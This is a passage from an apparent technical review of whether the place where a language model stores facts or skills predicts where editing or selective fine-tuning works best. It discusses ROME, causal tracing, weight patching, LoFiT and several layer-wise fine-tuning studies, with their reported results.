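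At that location, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. To test whether the MLPs caused this recovery, Meng and colleagues restored vectors as before but held the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest blocks then lost their effect, while those from higher blocks kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no such difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle blocks retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later blocks copies the result to the end of the prompt.

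### How ROME edits a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps one vector, the key, to a stored vector, the value. To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first finds the key for the Space Needle. It runs the model on short random texts that end with the name and averages the activations of the MLP's neurons at the name's last token.

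It then searches for a value: an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. Finally, ROME changes the matrix W so that the key k produces the new value v:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The researchers use Wikipedia text to estimate C, which describes how keys vary over ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The update is a single column times a single row, like a LoRA update of rank 1.

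For example, suppose C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The key is (1, 0), the weight matrix currently turns it into (2, 1), and the new value is (5, 1). Then Λ is (3, 0). The output for an unrelated key, (0, 1), doesn't change, but the output for a similar key, (0.6, 0.8), shifts by 0.6 × (3, 0) = (1.8, 0). An edit to one landmark can therefore affect others with similar keys.

Meng and colleagues tested for such spillover with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer, and how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects, where the answer should not have changed.

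| Editing method | New answer, original wording | New answer, other wordings | Right answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning one block | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tried ROME at different tokens and blocks. ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle blocks, roughly where causal tracing had found the fact. The paper presents this as evidence for its account of where and how the model stores facts.

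However, the same paper conjectures that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit to one of these MLPs shows only that it can hold the new fact, and the old fact may have been stored somewhere else.

### The argument for editing where the fact is

ROME relies on a line of reasoning that people also apply to tasks: the model computes something here, so this is where to train it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

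1. A measurement can find the part of the model that carries the fact while the model answers.
2. That part's own weights supply the fact, so it isn't merely passing on something from earlier blocks.
3. Changing those weights is more likely to change the answer than changing as many weights elsewhere.
4. It also does less damage to other facts and abilities.

If all four premises are true, someone who wants to change the fact should edit the part that the measurement found. Causal tracing provides evidence for the first, and the freezing experiment gives some support to the second. Testing the other two requires comparing edits in different places.

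### Tracing barely predicts where an edit will work

Meng and colleagues made such a comparison, but they averaged the tracing and editing results over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at each fact separately. If the argument is right, a fact traced to block 17 should be easier to edit in block 17 than a fact traced to block 5.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used GPT-J, a model with 28 blocks and 6 billion weights, and 652 facts from CounterFact that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, the study ran causal tracing, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine blocks in turn. It scored each edit by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

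At block 6, where ROME usually edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13). The correlation was close to zero at most other blocks. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in editing success they could explain statistically.

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
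| Tracing result | 1.6% |
| Which block they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once they knew which block they were editing, tracing that particular fact added almost nothing.

The case against tracing is slightly weaker than these figures suggest. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested block except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects how much worse the last block was than the others. Scores on reworded prompts are a fairer test because block choice explained only 27.9% of their variation. Adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3%, so tracing may help a little, but not enough to be of much use for choosing a block.

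Hase and colleagues checked whether their results might arise because facts are spread over so many blocks that almost any edit reaches part of the fact. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts for which tracing showed a strong effect in only a few blocks. The results hardly changed, and tracing raised the variation explained only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

The researchers also considered whether they had tested the wrong kind of edit, since tracing shows where a model carries the true answer, whereas their edits inserted a false one. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and replacing them with the answer the model gives when noise is added to the subject. They also trained the model to give the right answer despite that noise, which closely matches what tracing does. Tracing was most informative for this last kind of edit, but it explained at most 3.2 percentage points of extra variation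 in editing success, when they fine-tuned five neighbouring blocks.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one block can override what the model has gathered in earlier or later blocks. On this view, many blocks could store a fact, and some happen to do so. These results seriously weaken the premise that an edit is more likely to work where tracing finds the fact.

Causal tracing did help with choosing a token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested short factual prompts in two fairly small models, so their results may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

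### Training the same facts into 160 places

Location might matter more for ordinary training than for ROME, which makes an unusual kind of edit. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, after fixing a problem with how earlier studies had used fine-tuning. Those studies trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training. With this change, and using one fine-tuning method, LLaMA3-8B learned 99.7% of 1,000 facts, up from 75%, and Mistral-7B learned 100%, up from 41%. So when training a chosen block gives poor results, the cause may be the training procedure rather than the block.

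They then trained LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 facts in 160 places, one at a time. For each of its 32 blocks, they trained the whole block, all its attention weights, its whole MLP, or one of two MLP matrices. They did the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the same matrix in different blocks is a good test of location because the number of trained weights stays the same.

| Measure | Where results were best | Which parts did best |
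|---|---|---|
| Learning the new facts | Nearly everywhere | The second MLP matrix was the most reliable |
| Giving the new answer when reworded | Early blocks (about 3–8), with a smaller peak around 20–25 | Whole blocks and whole MLPs |
| Keeping general abilities | Early and late blocks, especially late ones | Single MLP matrices |

Almost any part of any block could learn the facts. Yang and colleagues infer that the ability to acquire knowledge is spread widely through a model. This is consistent with the override hypothesis, but they didn't trace the original facts, so they can't say how far each edit was from the old answer's location.

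The choice of block still affected how well edits carried over to new wordings and how much they damaged other abilities. Improving carry-over partly conflicts with preserving other abilities. Yang and colleagues gave priority to general abilities, measured by maths problems, MMLU and translation, because extra training examples can improve performance on reworded questions. They therefore chose the second MLP matrix in block 22 for LLaMA, the same matrix in block 6 for Qwen, and the whole of block 23 for Mistral.

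With these choices, they trained each model on 3,000 facts. On one dataset, LLaMA learned 99% of the facts and gave the new answer to 76% of reworded questions, while its average score on general tests fell only from 57.3 to 57.0. They chose these locations by trying many and comparing the results, without first working out where the models stored anything.

Their study also gives a reason to prefer small edits. Training all the weights, or several blocks together, worked poorly and disrupted the model's other abilities so much that the researchers left both options out of the comparison.

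### Every combination of blocks in a small model

Large models have too many combinations of blocks to test them all, but in *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested all 63 combinations in a model with six blocks and 31 million weights. For each combination, they trained the MLPs, the attention weights or both.

The researchers trained the model from scratch on artificial facts, each linking a subject to a value through one of six relationships, similar to a real person's employer or date of birth. The main version had 120,000 subjects and 400 possible values for each relationship. Because they had created all the facts, they could check exactly which ones an edit changed.

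Training a single block, or even just its MLP or just its attention weights, could be enough to change one fact or ten facts. Training any two or more blocks always worked. For edits to one fact, training fewer blocks generally did less harm to the rest of the model's knowledge.

The choice of blocks mattered more with ten facts. The runs that best preserved other facts trained the MLP in the first or last block, or attention in the last block. Training more blocks now tended to help slightly. With LoRA at rank 32, the model usually needed changes in several blocks to learn an edit fully, but at rank 64 or higher it didn't.

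Training only a few blocks worked less well when the researchers tried to make the model forget a whole relationship by giving every subject the same value for it. The edit required large changes, even though the model could have learned a simple rule to give that value whenever the relationship came up. Even with all blocks available for training, accuracy on the remaining facts fell from about 95% to 70–80%. With LoRA, the best results came from training whole blocks or only the MLPs. In another version of the data, forgetting required training both MLPs and attention, but not in every block.

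In that version, one relationship always determined another, so changing the first should also have changed the second. When the researchers edited several facts, the first relationship sometimes changed without the second, depending on which blocks they trained. This was more likely when they trained attention in the first block or the MLP in the last block. The location of an edit can therefore affect whether related facts change too, at least in this small model.

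Some of the apparent advantage of training only a few blocks may come from how Iofinova and Alistarh picked the best runs. There are 20 ways to choose three blocks out of six but only one way to choose all six. If chance affects the results, the best of 20 runs will usually beat a single run, even if training three blocks is no better than training six. The finding for single facts is better supported because it comes from comparing averages over all combinations.

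Iofinova and Alistarh also tested whether they could have used activation patching to choose which blocks to train. It pointed to the first block, where ROME worked best. But fine-tuning the last blocks changed the facts just as well as fine-tuning the first, and preserved other facts better. So a measurement that helps choose blocks for one editing method may be a poor guide for another. They also saw no sign that the six relationships used different blocks, although the facts in each were independent of those in the others.

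### Parts that only pass on a signal

Hase and colleagues tested only causal tracing and one other method, so a better way of locating facts might still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream from the parts that later extract it to produce the answer. It argues that causal tracing and attribution patching favour the extraction parts, and that this makes edits less robust.

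In support, it reports that edits guided by either method changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. But edits made without a location method did the same. The comparison also covers only which weights changed, and a small change to a crucial weight could matter more than large changes to many others.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that rearranged the blocks of Llama-2) test more directly whether a part is the source of a signal. They compare two versions of a model, such as before and after it learned to follow instructions. Activation patching copies a part's output from the trained version into the original, while weight patching copies the part's weights, so that the part computes its output from the input it receives in the original model.

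For example, a neuron in block 2 might learn during fine-tuning to detect the instruction "answer in capitals", and an attention head in block 14 might pass this signal on. The head's weights are the same before and after fine-tuning. Activation patching makes the head look important because copying its output into the original model also copies the signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect, since they are already the same and the original model still has no signal for the head to pass on. Copying the neuron's weights creates the signal, which the head then passes on.

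To measure this, Sun and colleagues needed a sign inside the model that it was about to follow an instruction. They ran the trained version with and without the instruction and took the average difference in the residual stream at one block. This gave them a direction, v, associated with following it. They then measured how similar the stream was to v in the original model (F₀), in the trained one (F₁), and in the original after they had copied in the weights of one part (Fₚ). The effect of those weights is

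E = (Fₚ − F₀) / (F₁ − F₀)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the original model, 0.8 in the trained one and 0.35 after copying, the part restores 0.15 of the 0.6 difference, or a quarter.

They applied this to six instructions, including answering in capitals and avoiding commas, in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. Their most detailed results are for answering in capitals. Activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle blocks, while weight patching picked out MLP neurons in early blocks. The two methods picked out few of the same parts.

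Removing parts and restoring them helped to explain the difference:

| Proposed role | Parts | Effect of removing them | Effect of restoring them in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Neurons in earlier blocks | Performance collapses | Much of the behaviour returns |
| Routing | Middle attention heads | Performance falls sharply | Little of it returns |
| Execution | Neurons in later blocks | Performance collapses | Much of it returns |

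The routing heads are necessary but can't create the signal themselves, as expected of parts that pass it on. The execution neurons turn the signal into text that follows the instruction. However, the line between source and execution is partly a matter of definition, because Sun and colleagues treated parts before the block where they measured v as possible sources of the signal and parts after it as possible executors.

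They also traced the signal backwards from the routing heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about half of the neurons that seemed to supply the top five heads were also among the sources found by weight patching. This supports their account, but the two rankings aren't fully independent because both favoured neurons whose weights had changed a lot between the versions.

Testing every neuron in the largest model with weight patching took about 20 days of computation, so Sun and colleagues mostly used a faster estimate based on gradients. In that model, the estimate found only about half of the full test's top 1,000 neurons.

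These results weaken the premise, in the argument about editing, that a part's own weights supply the information its activations carry. Sun and colleagues didn't test facts, so the premise may still hold for them. A test would need a pair of models, such as one model before and after it learns a fact, and could check whether the MLPs that causal tracing finds supply the information or only pass it on.

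The study also gives some evidence that finding the source is useful. Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into the original model restored a substantial share of its ability to follow instructions, and the parts chosen by weight patching worked better than those chosen by activation patching. Sun and colleagues also combined models trained for different skills. Using weight patching to set how much each model contributed to each part gave the best average score in three of four combinations. But these experiments copied weights already trained for the skill. Someone training a model to do something new has no such weights to copy, and training a different part might work just as well.

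### Where an edit can succeed and where it does least harm

An edit almost anywhere in the model seems able to make it give a new answer about a single fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part stored the old fact.

Location does affect how much harm an edit does, but the best location depends on which harm one wants to avoid. Hase and colleagues found that later blocks were usually better for preserving a model's knowledge of the edited subject, such as the fact that a particular island is an island, while most of their other measures favoured earlier blocks. Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict between answering reworded questions correctly and keeping general abilities.

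The argument's last premise, that editing a fact where the model stores it does less damage, could still be true for some better measure of storage, but causal tracing gives it little support. Hase and colleagues also scored how well each edit preserved facts about similar subjects, and tracing explained at most two percentage points of extra variation in those scores. For the standard ROME edit, the choice of block explained only about 1% of the variation, so the damage must have depended mostly on other things, such as the fact being edited.

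At present, the practical way to choose a block for editing facts is to try the same edit in several blocks, check the side effects that matter, and confirm the choice on facts not used to make it. Measuring where the model stores a fact would be useful if it could predict the outcome of an edit and save most of that work.

Facts may also be unusually easy to edit in blocks that don't store them. Changing a fact requires only a new answer to a narrow set of questions, and a single block can write that answer over the old one. A fixed answer wouldn't work for arithmetic, where the right answer changes with every question. The six-block model had difficulty forgetting a whole relationship, which suggests that broader changes can be harder and that the choice of blocks might matter more for them.

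## Training only selected blocks to teach a task

The choice of blocks may matter more for a skill such as arithmetic than for a single fact. Several studies have tested this by training only part of a model on a task. They found that training a small part is often enough, but their results differ on whether it has to be a particular part.

### What to compare the result with

Researchers usually choose which parts of the model to train by a score, such as the size of a part's gradient or how much performance on the task drops without that part. They then compare the result with that of training the whole model.

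Comparing the training of selected blocks with the training of all blocks can't show whether the selection was any good. Suppose a model scores 40 on a task before training, 70 after training all 32 blocks, and 71 after training only three selected blocks. If training three randomly chosen blocks also raises the score to 70, the selection added one point, and the experiment shows only that three blocks have enough weights to learn the task. If training random blocks raises it to 50, the selection added 21 points.

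Training only a few weights can work better than training all of them, regardless of where those few are, because almost any restriction makes it harder to memorise a small set of examples. A researcher therefore needs comparisons besides the one with full training, and each tests something different.

| Selected parts do better than | This suggests that |
|---|---|
| All the blocks | Training few weights is enough, or does less damage |
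| The same number of weights spread over all blocks | Concentrating the training helps |
| Random parts of the same size | The score finds better parts than chance does |
| Parts selected for another task | The best parts depend on the task |

One random set of blocks may do unusually well or badly by chance, so testing several is better. The training settings matter too, because a step size that suits 32 blocks may be too small for three.

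Some of the earliest work of this kind was on image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted trained networks to new conditions and found that training a few layers could match or beat training all of them. The best layers to train depended on what had changed. For example, when the images became blurred or noisy, training the first few layers worked best. A network that processes images in stages could produce this result even if no layer had a task of its own, because only its handling of the raw input has to change.

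### Selected heads against random heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, applied selective training to the attention heads of language models. Their method, LoFiT, trains twice. The first round finds the heads. It gives each head a list of scaling factors, A, which start close to zero and change the head's output z as follows:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. All the model's own weights stay frozen, and a penalty keeps most of the factors small. LoFiT then selects the heads with the largest factors and discards the factors themselves. In the second round, it trains an offset v for each selected head, which the model adds to the head's output:

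z ← z + v

In Llama-2 7B, Yin and colleagues selected 32 of the 1,024 heads. Each head outputs 128 numbers, so the finished adaptation has only 4,096 trained numbers.

They tested this on three tasks, with at most 500 training examples for each. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, MQuAKE tests whether the model can reason from an imagined change to a fact, and CLUTRR tests whether it can work out family relationships. For comparison, they also trained offsets on the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows their results averaged over Gemma-7B and two Llama-2 models.

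| Task | Untrained model | Random heads | Heads selected by LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| MQuAKE | 22.5% | 68.1% | 73.0% |
| CLUTRR | 63.2% | 88.2% | 88.7% |

Training randomly chosen heads raised accuracy by about 31 points across the three tasks, and training selected heads instead added only another 4. On CLUTRR, selection made almost no difference, and in Llama-2 13B the random heads did slightly better.

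Yin and colleagues also trained offsets on heads that they had selected for a different task. They report that heads selected for the task itself can give higher accuracy, even when the two tasks are as closely related as TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. This is a stricter test than a comparison with random heads, which would make heads look task-specific even if training them might help on any task. LoFiT also selected different heads in different models, and swapping these sets between models lowered performance.

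In another comparison, closer to the claim about blocks, they trained a probe on each block's attention heads to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then trained offsets on the heads in the blocks where the probe did best. Average accuracy was about 67%, below the 69% from heads scattered at random through the model. Much of the shortfall came from one result, 31.5% on TruthfulQA in Llama-2 13B, and in Llama-2 7B the heads chosen with the probe beat the random ones. Still, probe accuracy seems to be an unreliable way to choose which blocks to train.

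### Communities that changed most and gained little

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) also compared selected parts with random ones and found no clear benefit from selection.

They worked with three variants of Llama 2 and a collection of multiple-choice datasets. They linked each dataset to the cognitive skills it calls on, such as those involved in memory or social cognition, and to the model components that matter for it, which they identified by pruning. They then combined the two sets of links to connect skills to components. For instance, a component that matters for many datasets that call on a memory skill gets a strong link to that skill. An algorithm then grouped components with similar links into communities.

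Each community had its own mix of skills, and the mixes differed to a degree that chance would rarely produce. But when the researchers grouped the skills in a similar way, skills from the same standard category of cognitive science didn't reliably end up together. This is evidence that the communities specialise, but not according to those categories.

Bhandari and colleagues then trained the models on datasets that matched each community's skills. They trained only the matching community of components in one condition, a random set of the same size in another, and all the components in a third. They also tested the models without this training.

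Training the matching community changed the weights most, while training the random set or all the components changed them less and by similar amounts. But training all the components gave the highest accuracy, and the matching community had no clear advantage over the random set. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should use learning across the whole network instead of targeting rigidly chosen modules.

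The comparison with the random set matters most, because training all the components also means training more weights. It tests whether specialisation leads to targeted change, and in these models it didn't. The researchers did find differences between the communities, but those differences didn't help. This is stronger evidence against choosing parts by their function than finding no specialisation would have been.

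A better way of choosing components might still have worked. The method links skills to components only through datasets, so it can't separate two skills that nearly always appear in the same datasets. A community could also be too broad. If only a tenth of its components were useful for a task, a random set might contain nearly as many useful ones.

The difference in scores may also explain why LoFiT found a benefit and this study didn't. LoFiT selects heads after a trial round of training on the task, so its score measures how useful a head is to train. Pruning measures how much the model already relies on a component. A component can be essential because it already works well, so training may have little to improve. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues also chose single heads with probes, before any training, and those heads reached 71.9% on average, better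 than random heads but worse than the ones LoFiT selected.

### Three places to teach maths

Three studies of whole blocks used GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, and each had success with a different part of its model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) got its best results from training blocks a little before the middle. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) got its best results from training the first two blocks of one model. *AdaGradSelect* (Kumar, Gupta and Chawla, 2025) nearly matched full training by updating two blocks at a time, most often early ones.

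| Study | Model | Part trained | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy after training all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2-7B | Second fifth of the blocks | 37.5% | 28% |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | First two of 32 blocks | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Two of 25 blocks at each step | 50.7% | 51.5% |

The accuracies aren't comparable between rows because the models and training differ. Only the gap within each row bears on the choice of blocks.

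Zhao and colleagues divided their models into five equal bands of blocks and added LoRA matrices to one or more bands, keeping the total number of trained weights nearly constant. In OLMo2-7B, training only the second band from the input beat training all five by almost 10 points. The best choices in the larger models gained about 3 points. These were the middle three bands in the 13-billion-weight model and the second and third bands in the 32-billion-weight model. Training only one end of a model did worse than training all five bands. In the 13-billion-weight model, the first band alone reached 22%, compared with 27% for all five.

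The comparison with full training changes both the number of blocks trained and the rank. Fitting the same number of weights into fewer blocks requires a higher rank, which allows a more complex change in each block, and some of the gain might come from that. An extra experiment avoided this problem by comparing ten bands of equal size in the 13-billion-parameter model on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first band to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. Such a steady rise and fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

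But ToxiGen has nothing to do with arithmetic. If the middle blocks are the best ones to train for both maths and toxic language, they are probably good blocks to train in general, which would make sense if they do an intermediate stage of processing for many tasks. This supports choosing a band of blocks by its depth, but it isn't evidence that the band handles maths.

Zhao and colleagues also checked for side effects by measuring how well the trained 13-billion-parameter model predicted text from two other benchmarks. Training middle blocks changed its perplexity least, but the differences were only about 1% (14.54 against 14.70 for training all blocks, on one benchmark). They tested the third and fourth bands here, which weren't the blocks that gave this model its best maths score. So it isn't clear that a single choice of blocks gives both the best maths score and the smallest side effects.

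### Finding a bottleneck by lowering precision

Shao and colleagues tried to predict which band to train. They propose that a model first turns text into abstract concepts, then reasons about them, and finally turns the result back into text. To find the boundaries, they gave models the same questions in different languages and measured how similar the residual stream was across languages after each block. They placed the start of reasoning where this similarity stopped rising steeply. They also split the reasoning blocks into "active" ones and "idle" ones that barely changed the stream. In Llama-3 8B, the first two blocks turned text into concepts, the next 18 or 20 did active reasoning, the next 8 or 10 were idle, and the last two produced text.

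Next they used quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision, to look for the band that limits performance on a task. In one test they reduced a single band to 4 bits per weight and kept the rest at 16. In the reverse test they kept that band at 16 bits and reduced the rest to 4. They scored each band by subtracting the model's accuracy in the first test from its accuracy in the second, then trained the band with the highest score.

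Large bands have an advantage in this score. Suppose every block matters equally, and reducing its precision always costs c points. In a model with N blocks and full accuracy P, a band of n blocks then scores

(P − (N − n)c) − (P − nc) = (2n − N)c

If no block is special, a band of 18 out of 32 blocks scores 4c and a band of two scores −28c. On the three logic benchmarks, the large active band had the only positive score in Llama-3 8B, as this formula predicts. The test therefore gives little reason to think those blocks are special for logic.

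For maths, the first two blocks had the highest score, 3.1 (63.4 − 60.3), compared with 2.0 for the active band and 1.9 for the last two blocks. The size of the first two blocks can't explain their lead, but the result is uncertain because the accuracies behind these scores varied by up to 2.6 points between runs. When Shao and colleagues lowered the precision of one band at a time, the active band caused the largest drop, not the first two blocks.

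The training results are more informative because the bands that hadn't been selected were also trained. The first two blocks and the last two contain the same number of weights, so comparing them is a fair test of whether location matters.

| Benchmark | Untrained Llama-3 8B | First two blocks trained | Last two blocks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 50.0% | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.7% | 37.3% | 46.4% |
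| FOLIO (logic) | 55.4% | 53.4% | 55.5% |
| LogicalDeduction (logic) | 46.3% | 45.7% | 45.3% |

Training the first two blocks was 17 points better for maths and 9 points worse for ProofWriter. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. So in this model, the effect of training a given pair of blocks depends strongly on the task. This is good evidence for part of the claim about targeted change.

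The first two blocks don't necessarily do the model's maths. Nepal and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B, a closely related model, depends most on blocks 15 and 18 for GSM8K. Training the first two blocks may simply adjust how the model reads a maths problem, while the later blocks calculate as before.

It is also unclear whether the two-block version beat the full version because its training was concentrated. Shao and colleagues also used AdaLoRA, which spreads a limited number of trained weights over all the blocks according to their estimated importance. With the same number of weights as the two-block version, AdaLoRA reached 72.4% on GSM8K, compared with 74.0% for the two blocks and 67.8% for ordinary LoRA on all blocks. It therefore achieved most of the gain over ordinary LoRA without concentrating on those two blocks. However, AdaLoRA is an inconsistent control because it learned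 poorly on some of the other tasks.

For the logic tasks, the selected band contained more than half of the model's blocks. On two of the three benchmarks, training this band alone gave only slightly better results than training every block (e.g. 57.7% against 56.1% on ProofWriter). Without a comparison to a random set of 18 blocks, these results are weak evidence about which blocks matter.

Shao and colleagues warn against turning their findings into general rules about where a task belongs, because the limiting band depends on both the model and the task. For example, in their second model, Qwen2-7B, the same procedure selected the active band for maths, which was 23 of the 28 blocks. Training those blocks lowered the model's GSM8K score from 78.9% to 75.8%. Training only the first three blocks gave a similar score of 75.3%.

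### Whether large gradients mark the right blocks

Kumar and colleagues chose blocks by the size of their gradients. They added up the gradient sizes of all the weight matrices in each block and, at every training step, updated only the highest-scoring tenth of the blocks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, that meant two of the 25 blocks. (They also treat the table of token vectors and the final rescaling step as blocks.)

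Their full method, AdaGradSelect, reduces the work of ranking blocks. During the first pass through the training data, it sometimes picks the blocks with the largest gradients and otherwise draws blocks at random, favouring those it has picked often. After that, it always draws at random in this way. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy was within 0.8 points of full training, a difference of about ten of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test. Training was also about 12% faster and used 35% less memory. For Llama-3.2 1B, training a tenth of the blocks meant training one at a time, and accuracy was about 4 points below full training on both GSM8K and a harder maths test.

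The method trains only two of the 25 blocks at each step, but the choice changes from step to step, so many blocks may have changed by the end of the maths training. The study also doesn't compare the method with training randomly chosen blocks, which might work nearly as well. And because the method draws blocks by how often it has already picked them, it tends to preserve early choices. A block picked 30 times is about three times as likely to be picked again as one picked 10 times, even if its gradient has since become small.

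In the experiments that ranked blocks by gradient at every step, the first few blocks ranked highest far more often than later ones. Kumar and colleagues think this means early blocks contribute more to learning a new domain. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training and found the opposite pattern. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early blocks and over 0.10 in the last one. They suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the model.

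If the signal always faded like that, ranking blocks by gradient should favour late blocks, but in Qwen it didn't. The models differ, and Zhao and colleagues counted only attention weights. The training algorithm could also make the two measures differ. Kumar and colleagues used AdamW, a standard choice for language models, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A weight with consistently large gradients therefore doesn't move much further than one with consistently small gradients.

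Neither measure reliably shows which blocks to train. The last blocks of Zhao and colleagues' models changed most, but training only those blocks gave poor results. The communities that Bhandari and colleagues matched to a skill also changed most, but training them gave no clear gain over training random components.

These depth patterns may come from how gradients travel through a deep network, whatever the task. Repeating the measurements on unrelated tasks would help test this. If early blocks had the largest gradients for maths, French grammar and a dataset with scrambled answers, the pattern would not be specific to maths. Kumar and colleagues trained on only one dataset, a set of maths problems, so their results could reflect either the task or how gradients travel through the network. Measuring gradients in an untrained network with the same design would also help.

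### Different kinds of learning at different depths

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, varied both the task and the location. They taught Llama-3.1 8B five kinds of thing:

- A new word, such as "daxel" for a bird.
- A made-up fact, such as the capital of an invented country.
- A rule of behaviour, such as asking who an email is for when the request doesn't say.
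- A cause and its effect, such as a valve that lowers the temperature when it opens.
- A procedure, such as a device that is ready only after setup, activation and verification.

They made 25 examples of each kind, such as 25 different new words, and trained LoRA matrices in all 32 blocks or in a band of eight near the start, middle or end. They then scored whether the model had learned the material, including when they reworded the question; whether it could use the material in new situations; and whether it avoided using the material where it didn't apply, for example by answering "no" to "Is a daxel a chair?" The table gives these scores in that order, as percentages.

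| Kind of learning | All blocks | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 100 / 85 / 40 | 97 / 41 / 68 | 86 / 51 / 44 | 76 / 55 / 34 |
| New fact | 90 / 82 / 33 | 32 / 20 / 38 | 38 / 35 / 47 | 52 / 63 / 57 |
| Rule of behaviour | 94 / 94 / 90 | 84 / 88 / 73 | 88 / 90 / 86 | 93 / 88 / 64 |
| Cause and effect | 100 / 80 / 50 | 94 / 55 / 28 | 99 / 68 / 50 | 96 / 59 / 45 |
| Procedure | 83 / 69 / 75 | 75 / 34 / 44 | 76 / 62 / 76 | 60 / 59 / 82 |

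No band of blocks was best on every measure, and training all blocks gave the best scores for learning and for use in new situations in every row. Because training all blocks also meant training four times as many weights, Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two more sets of experiments with equal numbers of trained weights. They raised the rank in the smaller bands in one set and lowered it in the full model in the other.

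Training late blocks beat training early blocks at teaching models to use a new fact, by more than 40 points in the main experiment and in both sets of controls. Late blocks did better in all five models tested, though the gap ranged from 8 points in Gemma-2 9B to 63 in OLMo-2 7B.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Yang and colleagues that almost any block of a similar Llama model could learn new facts and that early blocks were best at answering reworded questions. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Ramnauth and Scassellati used eight examples per fact because that was just enough when they trained all the blocks. Early blocks might also learn the facts with more training. The facts also differed, since one study changed what a model said about real subjects and the other invented new ones.

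The results for rules of behaviour suggest that a model can learn an action without reliably learning when to use it. Training only late blocks taught the actions almost as well as training the full model, but the models often applied them in the wrong situations. All five models were 10 to 25 points better at withholding the actions in those situations when only middle blocks were trained.

The benefit of training early blocks for new words is less certain. In the main experiment, the model trained only in its early blocks held back 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the model trained in all blocks. When the full model used a lower rank so that both had the same number of trained weights, the order reversed, with 46% for early blocks and 51% for all blocks. The apparent benefit of choosing early blocks may therefore have come from training fewer weights.

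The early band's scores also fell between the main experiment and that control, although its settings were nominally the same in both, with eight blocks and a rank of 8. Its score for holding back fell from 68% to 46%, and the corresponding score for procedures fell from 44% to 11%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so differences of 20 or 30 points on this measure may not always mean much.

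A model can also score high for holding back because it has learned little. Before training, the model scored almost 100% on this measure for words and facts because it had learned nothing it could misapply. For facts, it scored higher after late-band training than after full training (57% against 33%), perhaps partly because late-band training taught it only half of the facts. But early-band training taught it even fewer, and it scored just 38%, so weak learning doesn't explain the whole difference.

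These experiments also measure only one side effect, misuse of the new material. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave tests of unrelated abilities to future work, so training a band of blocks could cause little misuse and still damage the model's arithmetic or translation. They also say their results don't imply separate modules for the five kinds of learning.

A map of the best blocks has limited use from one model to another, because results varied across the five models they compared. The kind of learning explained 25% of the variation in how training each band compared with training all the blocks, while the choice of model explained 34%. For new words, training early blocks beat training late ones by 5 to 21 points in four models, but did worse by 48 points in Qwen2.5-14B.

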